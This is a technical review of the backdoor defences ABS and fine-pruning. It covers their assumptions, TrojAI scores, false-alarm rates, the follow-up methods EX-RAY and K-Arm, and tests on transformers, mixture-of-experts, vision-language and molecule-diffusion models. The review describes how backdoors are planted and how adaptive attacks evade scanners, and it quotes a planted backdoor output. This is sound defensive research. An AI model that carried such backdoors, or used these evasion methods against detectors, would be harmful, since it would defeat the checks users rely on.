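A small patch made one age network assign 88% of the 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32. The next-highest age network scored 57%, and the median was 26%. The first network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, close to the average of 75.3% for the others. Liu and colleagues call it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, since nobody could check how its creator had trained it.

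The highest-scoring gender network reached 86%, with a patch that made it answer "female". This is much weaker evidence, because two others scored 83% and 80% and the median was 71%. High scores are also easier to reach with two classes. If half of the test images showed women and the score included them, a patch would reach 86% by changing the answer for only 72% of the men.

### Scanning without any clean images

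Some published models come with no sample images. For this case, Liu and colleagues used model inversion, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until the network confidently assigns it to a given class. They made one image this way for each CIFAR-10 class and gave them to ABS in place of photographs.

Of the 23 backdoored NiN networks, 20 still scored at least 80%. The artificial images have far higher logits for their own class than real photographs do, so a reconstructed trigger sometimes fails to overcome those logits. Liu and colleagues do not claim that ABS generally works without data. The result is promising, but it covers only one small architecture, and a clean network of that architecture had reached 80% even with real photographs.

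### Triggers larger than the search allows

Liu and colleagues describe ABS as insensitive to trigger size, but in their test on CIFAR-10 this was true only when the size limit for the reconstructed trigger, usually 6% of the image, was high enough. The table gives REASR in per cent.

| Size limit | 6% trigger | 10% trigger | 14% trigger | 19% trigger | 25% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100 | 100 | 33 | 58 | 40 |
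| 10% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 95 | 65 |
| 14% | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 75 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the standard limit on trigger size, a trigger covering a quarter of the image produced a score of only 40%, well within the range for clean CIFAR-10 networks. Whenever the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the score was 85% or higher. ABS can also find a trigger somewhat larger than the limit, presumably because part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

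A defender doesn't know the size of the trigger, so the obvious response is to set a generous size limit, though this caused false alarms with the TrojAI polygons. Liu and colleagues published no scores for clean networks under the higher limits, so their table shows how much a generous limit improves detection but not how many false alarms it causes.

### Backdoors that affect one class

To study triggers that do not work on every class, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ten label-specific backdoors, one for each class. Each trigger made the network label images of one class as the next class, so cats were labelled as deer and horses as ships. The triggers worked 93.7% of the time on average.

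One image per class was no longer enough, because a trigger that works only on cats has no effect on the other nine images, so Liu and colleagues added five images per class to check the reconstructed triggers. ABS then scored 100% for nine of the ten target labels and 17% for the tenth, ships.

ABS also scored 100% for "deer" on clean networks, again because of antlers, so its score for deer in the backdoored network is not evidence that it found the planted trigger. That leaves eight convincing detections. No other label scored above 50% on the clean networks. False alarms are more likely in this setting, as they were with the two blue octagonal signs.

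### Attackers who know about ABS

Most of the backdoors in these tests were not designed to evade ABS. Liu and colleagues therefore designed three adaptive attacks, each meant to ensure that no single neuron would reveal the backdoor. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with NiN, VGG and ResNet110, where the triggers still worked every time, and stopped strengthening an attack once it had reduced clean accuracy by more than 3%.

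ABS detected all of these networks, but only after Liu and colleagues raised the number of candidate neurons from 10 to 40. The attacks had evidently made the compromised neurons less conspicuous, but stimulating them still produced the harmful behaviour. Concealment also had a drawback for the attacker, since clean accuracy usually fell as the attack became stronger.

The wider search also takes longer. A defender cannot know whether the attacker has adapted, and so would have to examine 40 neurons in every network. On NiN, building ten triggers took 80 seconds, so building 40 would take about 320, and ABS would no longer be faster than Neural Cleanse there.

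More candidates also mean more chances of a false alarm. The chance that at least one mediocre pattern would score highly by luck, calculated earlier as 48% with ten patterns, rises to 92% with 40. Liu and colleagues give no scores for clean networks with 40 candidates, so it is unclear how well ABS could still distinguish them from backdoored ones.

### What a flag would mean in practice

More than half of the networks in the 2019 tests had a backdoor. The share would presumably be much smaller among models someone downloads and screens, so a positive result there would be more likely to be a false alarm.

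Suppose a company scans 1,000 networks, of which 10 have a backdoor. Its scanner flags 95% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. (These are invented rates, since the ABS experiments do not provide real ones.) The scanner flags 9.5 backdoored networks on average, and also 5% of the 990 clean ones, which is 49.5. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\Pr[\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

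so only about 16% of the flagged networks have a backdoor. With the mix of networks in the 2019 tests, the same scanner would be right about 96% of its flags.

The same problem arises in intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a system that checks a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if the system caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless entries, about a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does.

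The same is true of the invented scanner. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 16% to 17%, but lowering its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase that share to 49%. A negative result is more informative, because only about one in 1,900 of the networks that pass would have a backdoor, compared with one in 100 before the scan.

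A test on 144 clean networks is too small to show whether a scanner is good enough for this use. Even if ABS had flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, about a third of the flags in the example would be correct.

A second scan would help if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, about 11 or 12 of the 59 flagged networks would be flagged again, and nine of those would have a backdoor. But a network that relies heavily on antlers will probably fail both scans, so a follow-up check has to test for something else. EX-RAY, the Purdue group's later work on natural triggers, compares the features in a reconstructed trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets of features are mostly the same, it classifies the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues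 report that adding this check raised the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%.

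## What happens to ABS when its assumptions fail?

Liu and colleagues at Purdue describe ABS as a heuristic that makes "a few critical assumptions". One neuron must be able to raise the target label's score on its own. Each target label must have only one trigger, which must work on inputs of every class and be either a patch within the size limit or a simple filter. The defender must also be able to read and set activations, because ABS cannot run without that access. If any other assumption fails, ABS still returns a verdict, but it may be wrong.

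### Is one neuron enough?

Because ABS holds the rest of a layer fixed, it can miss a backdoor that needs two neurons to change together. Liu and colleagues say that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons without much change to the program, but the search would be far larger. The ResNet-18 with 4,810 neurons mentioned earlier has about 11.6 million pairs of neurons.

Dhonthi and colleagues designed AGNES mainly to save time, but their experiment also bears on whether stimulating a single neuron is enough to find a trigger. In fully connected networks, AGNES merges neurons that behave alike on clean images into one neuron, which takes over the outgoing weights of the whole group. Raising the merged neuron's activation therefore has the same effect as raising that of every neuron in the group. They tested three such networks, trained on German traffic signs, with five semi-transparent triggers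 each. AGNES found a working trigger in all 15 combinations. ABS, which stimulates one neuron at a time, found one in 14, so a single neuron was almost always enough in these networks.

Those backdoors were not designed to spread over several neurons. The original ABS paper tested adaptive attacks that were, and ABS still detected them when it examined 40 candidate neurons instead of ten.

ABS can miss a backdoor because it ranks the compromised neuron too low. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen et al., 2021) describes a backdoored network from the first round of TrojAI in which ABS ranked the compromised neuron 134th. ABS tried to reconstruct triggers from only the top ten neurons, so it missed the backdoor, and would have done so even with the top 40.

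### ABS in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI tested several of the assumptions at once. In each round, IARPA gave competitors at least a thousand practice networks and told them which ones had backdoors. Each competitor then submitted a scanner, which IARPA ran on its own server against 100 to 288 other networks.

The first four rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, used image classifiers. Their inputs showed an artificial traffic sign in front of a street scene, and the triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters. Some triggers worked on only one class. Round 4 added networks with several backdoors, as well as triggers that worked only at a particular position on the sign. In that round, competitors also received only 2 to 5 clean images per class instead of 10 to 20.

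The Purdue group entered the changed version of ABS, which also tries to raise the target label's logit. A scanner had to give each network a probability $p_i$ of having a backdoor, and IARPA ranked scanners by their cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. A scanner that answered 50% for every network would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and IARPA's target was half of that. Competitors also received an AUC, the probability that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

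Two papers from the Purdue group report results on IARPA's server for ABS and for their own improvements, EX-RAY and K-Arm. The table gives the loss, with the AUC in brackets.

| Round | ABS, in the EX-RAY paper | ABS with EX-RAY | ABS, in the K-Arm paper | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.64 (0.70) | 0.30 (0.91) |
| 2 | 0.685 (0.736) | 0.324 (0.892) | 0.76 (0.53) | 0.35 (0.90) |
| 3 | 0.541 (0.822) | 0.323 (0.900) | 0.84 (0.56) | 0.29 (0.91) |
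| 4 | 0.894 (0.549) | 0.322 (0.902) | 0.87 (0.48) | 0.33 (0.90) |

Four of the seven results for ABS alone are worse than giving every network a 50% probability of being backdoored. ABS did much better in the 2019 tests, where a single cut-off would have separated clean from backdoored networks almost perfectly on two datasets.

The two papers report different AUCs for ABS in round 3, 0.82 in one and 0.56 in the other, even though they share most of their authors. They probably used different settings or versions of ABS, so the exact size of each improvement is uncertain. But EX-RAY and K-Arm both reached an AUC of about 0.9 in every round they report, so there is little doubt that they helped. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, lists scores by team. It gives Purdue an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 in these four rounds but has no separate entry for ABS.

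### Most of the errors were false alarms

Liu, Shen and colleagues, who developed EX-RAY, also ran ABS on the practice networks from rounds 2 to 4. They counted how many backdoored networks and how many clean ones ABS flagged, two numbers missing from the 2019 tests. The table shows both as percentages.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored, ABS | Clean, ABS | Backdoored, ABS with EX-RAY | Clean, ABS with EX-RAY |
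|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygons | 92 | 39 | 72 | 3 |
| 2, filters | 94 | 53 | 74 | 6 |
| 3, polygons | 93 | 41 | 79 | 9 |
| 3, filters | 85 | 66 | 59 | 8 |
| 4, polygons | 96 | 70 | 73 | 11 |
| 4, filters | 92 | 75 | 67 | 9 |

ABS rarely missed a backdoor in these tests, but it flagged between 39% and 75% of the clean networks. Some of these false alarms were deliberate, because Liu, Shen and colleagues set a generous limit on trigger size (between 900 and 1,600 pixels) so that ABS would miss few planted triggers and EX-RAY would have many false alarms to remove.

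The false-alarm rate was highest in round 4, which Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of clean images. A trigger that affects one class needs to work only on images of that class, so the scanner may have as few as two images to test it on. This result weakens the original claim that one image per class is enough.

### How EX-RAY recognises a natural difference

To compare a reconstructed trigger with the natural difference between two classes, EX-RAY splits the network at an inner layer into a first part $g$ and a second part $h$. Given an image $x_V$ from the original class $V$ and an image $x_T$ from the target class $T$, it looks for the smallest mask $M$, with one value between 0 and 1 per channel, such that

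$$h\big(g(x_V)(1-M) + g(x_T)M\big) = T, \qquad h\big(g(x_T)(1-M) + g(x_V)M\big) = V$$

Copying the masked channels from the target image into the other image changes its label to $T$, and copying them in the opposite direction changes the target image's label to $V$. EX-RAY requires both label changes because a patch can change a label by suppressing features of the original class as well as by adding features of the target class. In practice, it finds one mask that works for many pairs of images.

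EX-RAY computes a mask $M_1$ for the difference between the two classes, and a mask $M_2$ for the difference between images of $V$ with and without the reconstructed trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta\, \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five channels and $M_1$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If $M_2$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5, which is all of the smaller mask, so the trigger looks natural. If $M_2$ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is only 0.2 out of 1.7 and the trigger looks planted.

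The optimisation can also find two quite different masks for the same natural difference. EX-RAY therefore swaps the two masks and classifies the trigger as natural if more than 80% of the images still change class as intended. The whole check took about 95 seconds per network, on top of 337 seconds for ABS.

EX-RAY also lowers the detection rate. For polygon triggers in round 2, it removed 199 of 218 false alarms but also 56 of 254 correct detections. Most users would accept this trade-off. If one network in a hundred has a backdoor, as in the earlier screening example, about 2% of ABS's flags would be correct without EX-RAY and 17% with it.

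EX-RAY can fail when a planted trigger resembles a real difference between classes. In one network, the two classes had red and white borders and the trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. EX-RAY can also fail to filter out a false alarm when two classes are so alike that almost any small patch makes the network classify one as the other.

An attacker can create such a resemblance on purpose. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested a backdoor that made triggered images look like the target class inside the network. ABS with EX-RAY could still detect it, but at the strongest usable setting it also flagged 65% of clean networks. The attack lowered the network's clean accuracy from 89% to 82%.

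### Triggers made of ordinary features

The trigger in a composite backdoor is a combination of ordinary features already found in the dataset, such as two particular people appearing in the same photograph. This breaks the assumption that the trigger is a small fixed pattern, because the two people can look different each time. Liu, Shen and colleagues report that neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse could detect composite backdoors in the paper that introduced them, because a size limit large enough to include the trigger produced too many false alarms.

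They then ran their own tests on three kinds of large trigger, raising the size limit to match. One, the reflection backdoor, uses a faint reflection of another image, as if photographed through glass. Another, the hidden-trigger backdoor, uses a patch that never appears in the training data and must be fairly large to work, about 60 × 60 pixels on ImageNet.

| Backdoor | Backdoored networks flagged, ABS | Clean networks flagged, ABS | Backdoored, with EX-RAY | Clean, with EX-RAY |
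|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 17 |

For composite triggers, ABS could reconstruct patterns covering up to 600 of the image's 1,024 pixels. With this limit, it flagged every network, so its verdicts could not separate backdoored networks from clean ones. EX-RAY could still use the reconstructed patterns. For example, one composite trigger combined a car with an airplane to produce the label "bird", and ABS reconstructed a pattern with wheels, which EX-RAY identified as uncharacteristic of birds.

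These results come from five or six backdoored networks of each kind, so they show that the approach can work but give only a rough idea of how often. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, presents comparing features as the answer to complex triggers in general.

Shen and colleagues got a very different result for hidden triggers. ABS correctly classified all 13 networks they tested, six with this kind of backdoor and seven without, but took an average of 389,000 seconds (four and a half days) per network. The low accuracy in the table may therefore be due more to the settings than to a basic inability of ABS to find such triggers.

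### Beyond simple filters

ABS's one-layer transformation can represent photo filters, and ABS flagged 85% to 94% of the networks with filter triggers in TrojAI. But it also flagged more than half of the clean networks when it searched for filters, so the transformation is flexible enough to make a network without a backdoor misclassify images.

Later tools from the TrojAI programme handle more complex transformations. Reese and colleagues describe FeatureRE, which searches for a pattern in the network's inner features as well as in the pixels. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included the image-warping backdoor WaNet. UNICORN learns the transformation together with the trigger, and its reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images across eight kinds of attack. This figure measures only how well UNICORN recovers triggers from backdoored networks, so its false-alarm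 rate would have to be measured separately.

Another team in the programme designed GRASP, a backdoor that breaks the less obvious assumption that gradient descent can find the trigger. They report that it evades gradient-based detectors. ABS ranks neurons without gradients but uses them to reconstruct triggers, so it is probably vulnerable too.

### How K-Arm divides the search

K-Arm reconstructs a patch for each label, as Neural Cleanse does, instead of searching for a compromised neuron. Detecting backdoors that work on only one original class takes much more computation, because the scanner has to try every pair of original and target classes. A network with $N$ classes needs $N$ searches for general triggers and $N(N-1)$ for pairs, or $N^2$ in total. With 23 classes, that is 529 searches.

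Shen and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play next. K-Arm gives every search a short start and then repeatedly chooses one to continue. It usually picks the search with the highest score:

$$A = \frac{\text{first trigger size} - \text{current trigger size}}{\text{time spent}} + \frac{100{,}000}{\text{current trigger size}}$$

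The published formula reverses the first difference, which would penalise progress, so this version follows the explanation in the paper's text. Suppose one search has reduced its trigger from 2,000 pixels to 1,000 in ten seconds, and another has gone from 900 to 800 in the same time. Their scores are 100 + 100 = 200 and 10 + 125 = 135, so K-Arm continues with the first, although its trigger is still larger. In 30% of rounds, K-Arm picks a search at random, so it can return to a label it wrongly neglected. At the end, it classifies a TrojAI network as backdoored if the smallest trigger is below 300 pixels.

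Besides using the bandit rule, K-Arm discards labels whose logits are rarely near the top, which reduces 1,000 ImageNet labels to about 20. It can do this because poisoned training images combine ordinary features of other classes with the target label, so the target's logit tends to be fairly high even on clean images. In rounds 2 to 4, discarding labels cut the average scanning time from 1,773 seconds to 138, and accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%.

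The other addition deals with natural triggers. If two classes are similar, a small patch can make the model misclassify either as the other. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm also searches in reverse and treats a pair as suspicious if the reverse trigger is much harder to find. This raised accuracy to 89%.

On the practice networks with polygon triggers, the best version of K-Arm classified 89% to 91% correctly in each of the four rounds, compared with 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% for ABS. K-Arm was also two to five times faster. These accuracy figures do not fit Reese and colleagues' description of the gain as slight.

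Accuracy is a misleading measure for ABS here. In round 4, 504 of the 647 networks compared were clean, so calling every network clean would have been right 78% of the time, almost as often as ABS was. In the EX-RAY paper, ABS classified only 44% of the same mix correctly, far below that 78%, probably because of the generous size limit. EX-RAY's largest gain was about 41 points, and part of it probably comes from correcting that limit.

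K-Arm can also miss backdoors. Shen and colleagues exclude composite triggers and other large triggers from its scope. In about 10% of the backdoored networks they examined, the true target label never ended up with the smallest trigger. They also tested an attack that lowers the target label's logit on clean images, so that K-Arm discards that label before searching. Detection fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' clean accuracy also fell, from 80% to 65.5%, which a user would probably notice.

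### Who ran these tests?

Most of this evidence comes from people close to ABS. Its first author, Yingqi Liu, is also joint first author of the EX-RAY and K-Arm papers. These researchers are unlikely to have misunderstood ABS, but they were using it as a baseline for newer methods. IARPA built the TrojAI networks and ran the final tests, so those scores are more independent, although the Purdue group chose the settings. BackdoorBench could have provided an outside comparison, but its 32 defences do not include ABS.

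Dhonthi and colleagues, who had no part in developing ABS, compared it with Neural Cleanse. When the trigger was an opaque red patch, ABS found at least one working trigger in all seven of their backdoored networks, and Neural Cleanse did so in five. This supports the original claim that ABS finds small patches more reliably than Neural Cleanse. But they scanned no clean networks, so their results don't show whether ABS would have raised as many false alarms on traffic-sign networks as it did in TrojAI.

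## Do the two defences work on transformers and other newer models?

Fine-pruning and ABS were both designed for convolutional image classifiers, whereas most newer models are transformers. Researchers have tried fine-pruning on several kinds of newer model, with results ranging from complete removal of the backdoor to almost no effect. The original results for ABS may not hold for newer models, because several steps of the method assume a network made of ReLU layers.

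### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. In text, a token represents a word or part of a word. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. DeiT-Small, for example, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and adds an extra token named CLS, whose final value it uses to predict the class.

The network is a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention lets the tokens take in information from one another. A two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each token $x$ separately:

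$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

A transformer block adds its results to the token instead of replacing it. The hidden neurons of the MLP are the closest equivalent of the channels that fine-pruning deletes. But a transformer has no last convolutional layer, so the defender has to choose which blocks to prune. Each neuron also has a separate activation for every token, so the defender has to choose which tokens to average over.

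Many transformers use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a neuron's total $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. The output is about 3 when $s$ is 3, −0.16 when $s$ is −1, and −0.004 when $s$ is −3. Because the output is almost never exactly zero, "dormant" needs a new definition. A plain average can mislead, because a neuron that outputs 0.15 on half the images and −0.15 on the rest has an average of zero, although it responds to all of them.

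The zero-gradient argument for why fine-tuning fails also holds only approximately, because GELU's slope is tiny but not exactly zero when a neuron's total input is far below zero.

### Stimulating one neuron in a transformer

In a transformer, ABS can still set a hidden neuron to different values and record the logits. But GELU and attention are smooth functions, so the curve of logits against the neuron's value no longer consists of straight pieces, and there are no turning points between pieces to calculate. Sampling still works, but three samples on a straight line are weaker evidence that the curve is straight between them.

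Layer normalisation causes a more serious problem. It repeatedly rescales each token in a transformer by subtracting the mean of the token's numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two images produce the tokens (1, 3, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 3, 1), and a stimulated neuron adds 1,000 to the first number of each. After normalisation, both tokens are approximately (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so almost all of the difference between the two images is lost.

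If ABS stimulates a neuron strongly enough on the token that determines the class, the logits approach the same values for every image. Almost any neuron will then consistently favour some class, whether or not the network has a backdoor. ABS keeps the smallest rise across images to discard neurons that work on only some of them, and this filter would be much less effective. A version for transformers would probably have to limit stimulation to activations that real inputs can produce, which is hard when the defender has never seen a triggered input.

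### A vision transformer with few neurons to spare

In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026; not the team that designed K-Arm) tested fine-pruning on DeiT-Small with ImageNet photographs. They made the backdoor by changing the weights directly, without any training, and designed it to respond when at least two of three small patches appeared in the image. Before any defence, clean accuracy was 78.88%, and attack success averaged 98.3% with two patches and was 100% with all three.

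They ranked the hidden neurons of all 12 blocks by their average absolute activation on the CLS token, using about 15 clean images per class. They then deleted neurons in batches of 0.5% until accuracy on other images had fallen by more than four percentage points. They reached that point after deleting only 644 of 18,432 neurons (3.49%), when accuracy was 74.36%. One epoch of fine-tuning raised accuracy to 79.55%, but the attack still succeeded 92.51% of the time with two patches and 100% with three.

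Deleting more neurons did not help. With 7% deleted and no fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell to 57.26% and the backdoor worked as well as before. By contrast, in the convolutional networks of 2018, defenders could remove more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons with little loss of accuracy.

Shen and colleagues report that the neurons controlling the backdoor are highly active on clean images. In the first block, the crucial neuron was the second most active of 1,536. But this may be an artefact of how they measured activity. They recorded the output of the MLP's first linear layer, which in the standard implementation is the value before GELU is applied. A neuron that has to stay off on clean images needs a value well below zero. A value of −6 has an absolute value of 6, which makes the neuron look very active, but its output after GELU is almost zero.

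Under the original definition, which averages what a neuron passes on to the next layer, such a neuron would be dormant and among the first pruned. Ranking by absolute totals may also explain why pruning damaged the model so much, because it keeps neurons that are firmly off and deletes neurons whose totals are near zero, where GELU still responds to small changes. The ranking also ignores a neuron's activity on the 196 patch tokens. The experiment shows that this version of fine-pruning fails, but a version that measured activations after GELU might do much better.

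The fine-tuning was also gentle, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Clean accuracy ended up higher than before the defence, so the defender could have trained harder and accepted some loss of clean accuracy.

### When a router chooses the neurons

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its MLPs with many alternatives, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This makes dormancy ambiguous, since a neuron's average activation may be low either because it responds to little or because the router rarely uses its expert.

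te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, tested fine-pruning on V-MoE, a vision model with 14.7 billion weights. Its router picks two of 32 experts for each patch and drops about half of the patches altogether. They trained one backdoor with a black square in the corner of the image, and another with small squares over the main object, where the router is more likely to process them. In both cases they poisoned 0.1% of the ImageNet training data.

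They pruned neurons inside the experts and then fine-tuned for five epochs. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. The clean accuracy is for the second backdoor.

| Neurons pruned | Attack success, corner: pruned | Then fine-tuned | Attack success, object: pruned | Then fine-tuned | Clean accuracy: pruned | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | – | 93.3 | – | 91.7 | – |
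| 10% | 61.2 | 4.5 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 88.1 | 91.1 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 3.8 | 92.4 | 33.6 | 82.5 | 90.5 |
| 30% | 62.1 | 4.1 | 91.5 | 31.4 | 73.8 | 90.1 |

Pruning reduced attack success by at most 2.4 points, and almost all of the improvement came after fine-tuning. Raising the pruning rate from 10% to 30% lowered the stronger attack's final success rate by less than four points and clean accuracy by one point. Without a result for fine-tuning alone, we can't rule out that pruning made the fine-tuning more effective, but the small differences between pruning rates suggest that pruning contributed little.

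According to te Lintelo and colleagues, pruning fails because the same experts process both squares on the main object and important ordinary features. This cannot be the whole explanation, since pruning failed just as badly against the square in the corner. Placement seems to matter for fine-tuning, which reduced the stronger backdoor's success rate to about a third of its original value and the weaker one's to about a sixteenth.

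The router may partly explain why fine-tuning worked. For an image with the corner square, routing maps show that the repaired model processed the patch containing the trigger less often than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have kept the trigger away from the experts without erasing their response to it.

### Models that describe pictures

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the image into tokens, a small adapter converts them into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Companies often customise such a model by training only the adapter, so an attacker who does this training for them can put a backdoor in the adapter.

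Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The backdoor made the models write "you have been hacked lol", either alone or inside an otherwise normal answer. The researchers used six attacks and two tasks, captioning images and answering questions about them. Before any defence, the attacks worked on 82% to 100% of images with the trigger.

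For fine-pruning, they ranked the adapter's neurons by average activation on clean data. They then chose the largest pruning ratio between 10% and 95% that kept the clean score within 2.5% of its original value, and fine-tuned the adapter for two epochs on 1,000 clean examples. Each cell in the table gives the remaining attack success in per cent, first for the same fine-tuning alone and then for fine-pruning.

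| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 98.4 / 0.6 | 99.2 / 4.5 | 59.0 / 96.9 | 7.2 / 94.3 |
| Blended image | 93.2 / 86.9 | 98.1 / 97.9 | 19.3 / 55.1 | 0.2 / 62.5 |
| WaNet (warping) | 96.3 / 52.3 | 87.5 / 21.7 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 0 / 54.9 |
| ISSBA (hidden text) | 83.6 / 17.0 | 94.3 / 89.5 | 36.9 / 16.0 | 0 / 0 |
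| TrojVLM (patch) | 96.1 / 3.7 | 99.0 / 69.9 | 96.1 / 70.3 | 0 / 99.8 |
| VLOOD (patch) | 28.3 / 0.8 | 95.5 / 0 | 91.0 / 22.7 | 94.0 / 0 |

On LLaVA, fine-pruning left a lower attack success rate than fine-tuning alone in all 12 cases, often by a wide margin. LLaVA's adapter is a simple two-layer network, much closer to the networks fine-pruning was designed for than a whole transformer is. The blended trigger was the hardest to remove, as it was in image classifiers.

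The results for Qwen3-VL are harder to interpret. On question answering, fine-tuning alone almost eliminated five of the six backdoors, but it also lowered the model's score on clean questions from about 84% to between 9% and 65%. In the sixth case, the model kept its accuracy and the backdoor still worked 94% of the time. The low figures for fine-tuning in that column therefore come from models too inaccurate to use.

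Fine-pruning, with the same fine-tuning settings, kept the score between 84% and 88% in all six cases. It's odd that deleting neurons first would protect a model from damage during fine-tuning. BackdoorBench reported a similarly puzzling result, with networks changing less after fine-pruning than after fine-tuning alone. The two fine-tuning runs may differ in some way that the description leaves out, or training at this learning rate may be so unstable that the outcome depends on chance.

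Fine-pruning reduced attack success to below 5% in 8 of the 24 cases and left it above 50% in 12. A defender could not have used the models' scores on clean data to tell these two groups apart.

### Directions instead of neurons

Yang and colleagues look for backdoors in the directions of an adapter's weight update, because they think individual neurons are the wrong place to look. They subtract the adapter's published weights from the suspect ones to obtain the update $\Delta W$, and use a singular value decomposition to find its main directions, each a weighted combination of a layer's inputs. When they compared backdoored adapters with honestly trained ones, most directions were less than 30° apart, but each backdoored adapter had at least one direction more than 70° from every direction in the honestly trained one.

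Their own defence, OrthoPurify, removes the unusual directions. If the columns of $D$ are those directions, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

To find out what an update without a backdoor would look like, the defender trains the published adapter for a few steps on 64 clean examples. This method reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 cases. With the BadNets patch on LLaVA, OrthoPurify removed three of the ten main directions, which carried only 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared weights). Removing three of the ten at random left an average attack success rate of 71%, with large differences between attempts, so the defence depends on which directions are removed.

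A backdoor that uses a direction could be hard for ABS to find. Suppose a trigger moves a layer by 10 units along a direction that involves 100 neurons equally, so each neuron changes by only 1. To move the layer equally far along that direction by changing one neuron, ABS would have to raise that neuron's activation by 100, which may be far beyond its normal range. But the experiment does not show how many neurons these directions involve, and a direction can point almost entirely along one neuron.

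There is some evidence that fine-pruning leaves most of this structure in place. On LLaVA, the older defences that Yang and colleagues tested, including fine-pruning, all kept at least 93% of the update's energy along the unusual directions. They also retrained defended models on a few poisoned examples. As few as 50 restored a high attack success rate after fine-pruning, while models repaired with OrthoPurify relearned the backdoor more slowly. A model that had never had a backdoor would have been a useful comparison, because it might also have learned one from 50 examples.

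Unlike fine-pruning, OrthoPurify needs a trusted copy of the weights from before the suspect training. Its results also come from its own designers. But they did test it against an attacker who tries to keep the update close to an honest one, and the defence still worked after they lowered, from 50° to 20°, the angle at which it treats a direction as suspicious.

### Models that generate molecules

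Diffusion models generate data by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) studied DiGress, which generates molecules as graphs with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*. The trigger is in the starting noise. The backdoored model generates valid molecules from ordinary noise, but chemically impossible ones from noise drawn from a distribution the attacker has chosen.

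Researchers applied fine-pruning to a model trained on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. They ranked neurons by their activity on five batches of clean data, pruned the least active ones, and fine-tuned the model for five epochs.

| Neurons pruned | Attack success (%) | Valid molecules from ordinary noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 97 |
| 10% | 95 | 97 |
| 20% | 67 | 97 |
| 30% | 54 | 86 |
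| 40% | 47 | 55 |

Fine-tuning alone, even for 100 epochs, left attack success at 98% or 99%. Also pruning 20% of the neurons lowered it to 67% without reducing validity. A defender who stopped pruning when validity began to fall would still have a model whose backdoor worked more than half the time.

After 40% pruning, Wang and colleagues still report an attack success rate of 47%, counting every invalid molecule generated from the attacker's noise as a success. But 45% of the molecules generated from ordinary noise are also invalid at that point, so the backdoor adds only two percentage points to the model's normal failure rate. Pruning may have nearly eliminated the backdoor by then, but it has also made the model useless.

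### Backdoors in the timing of a signal

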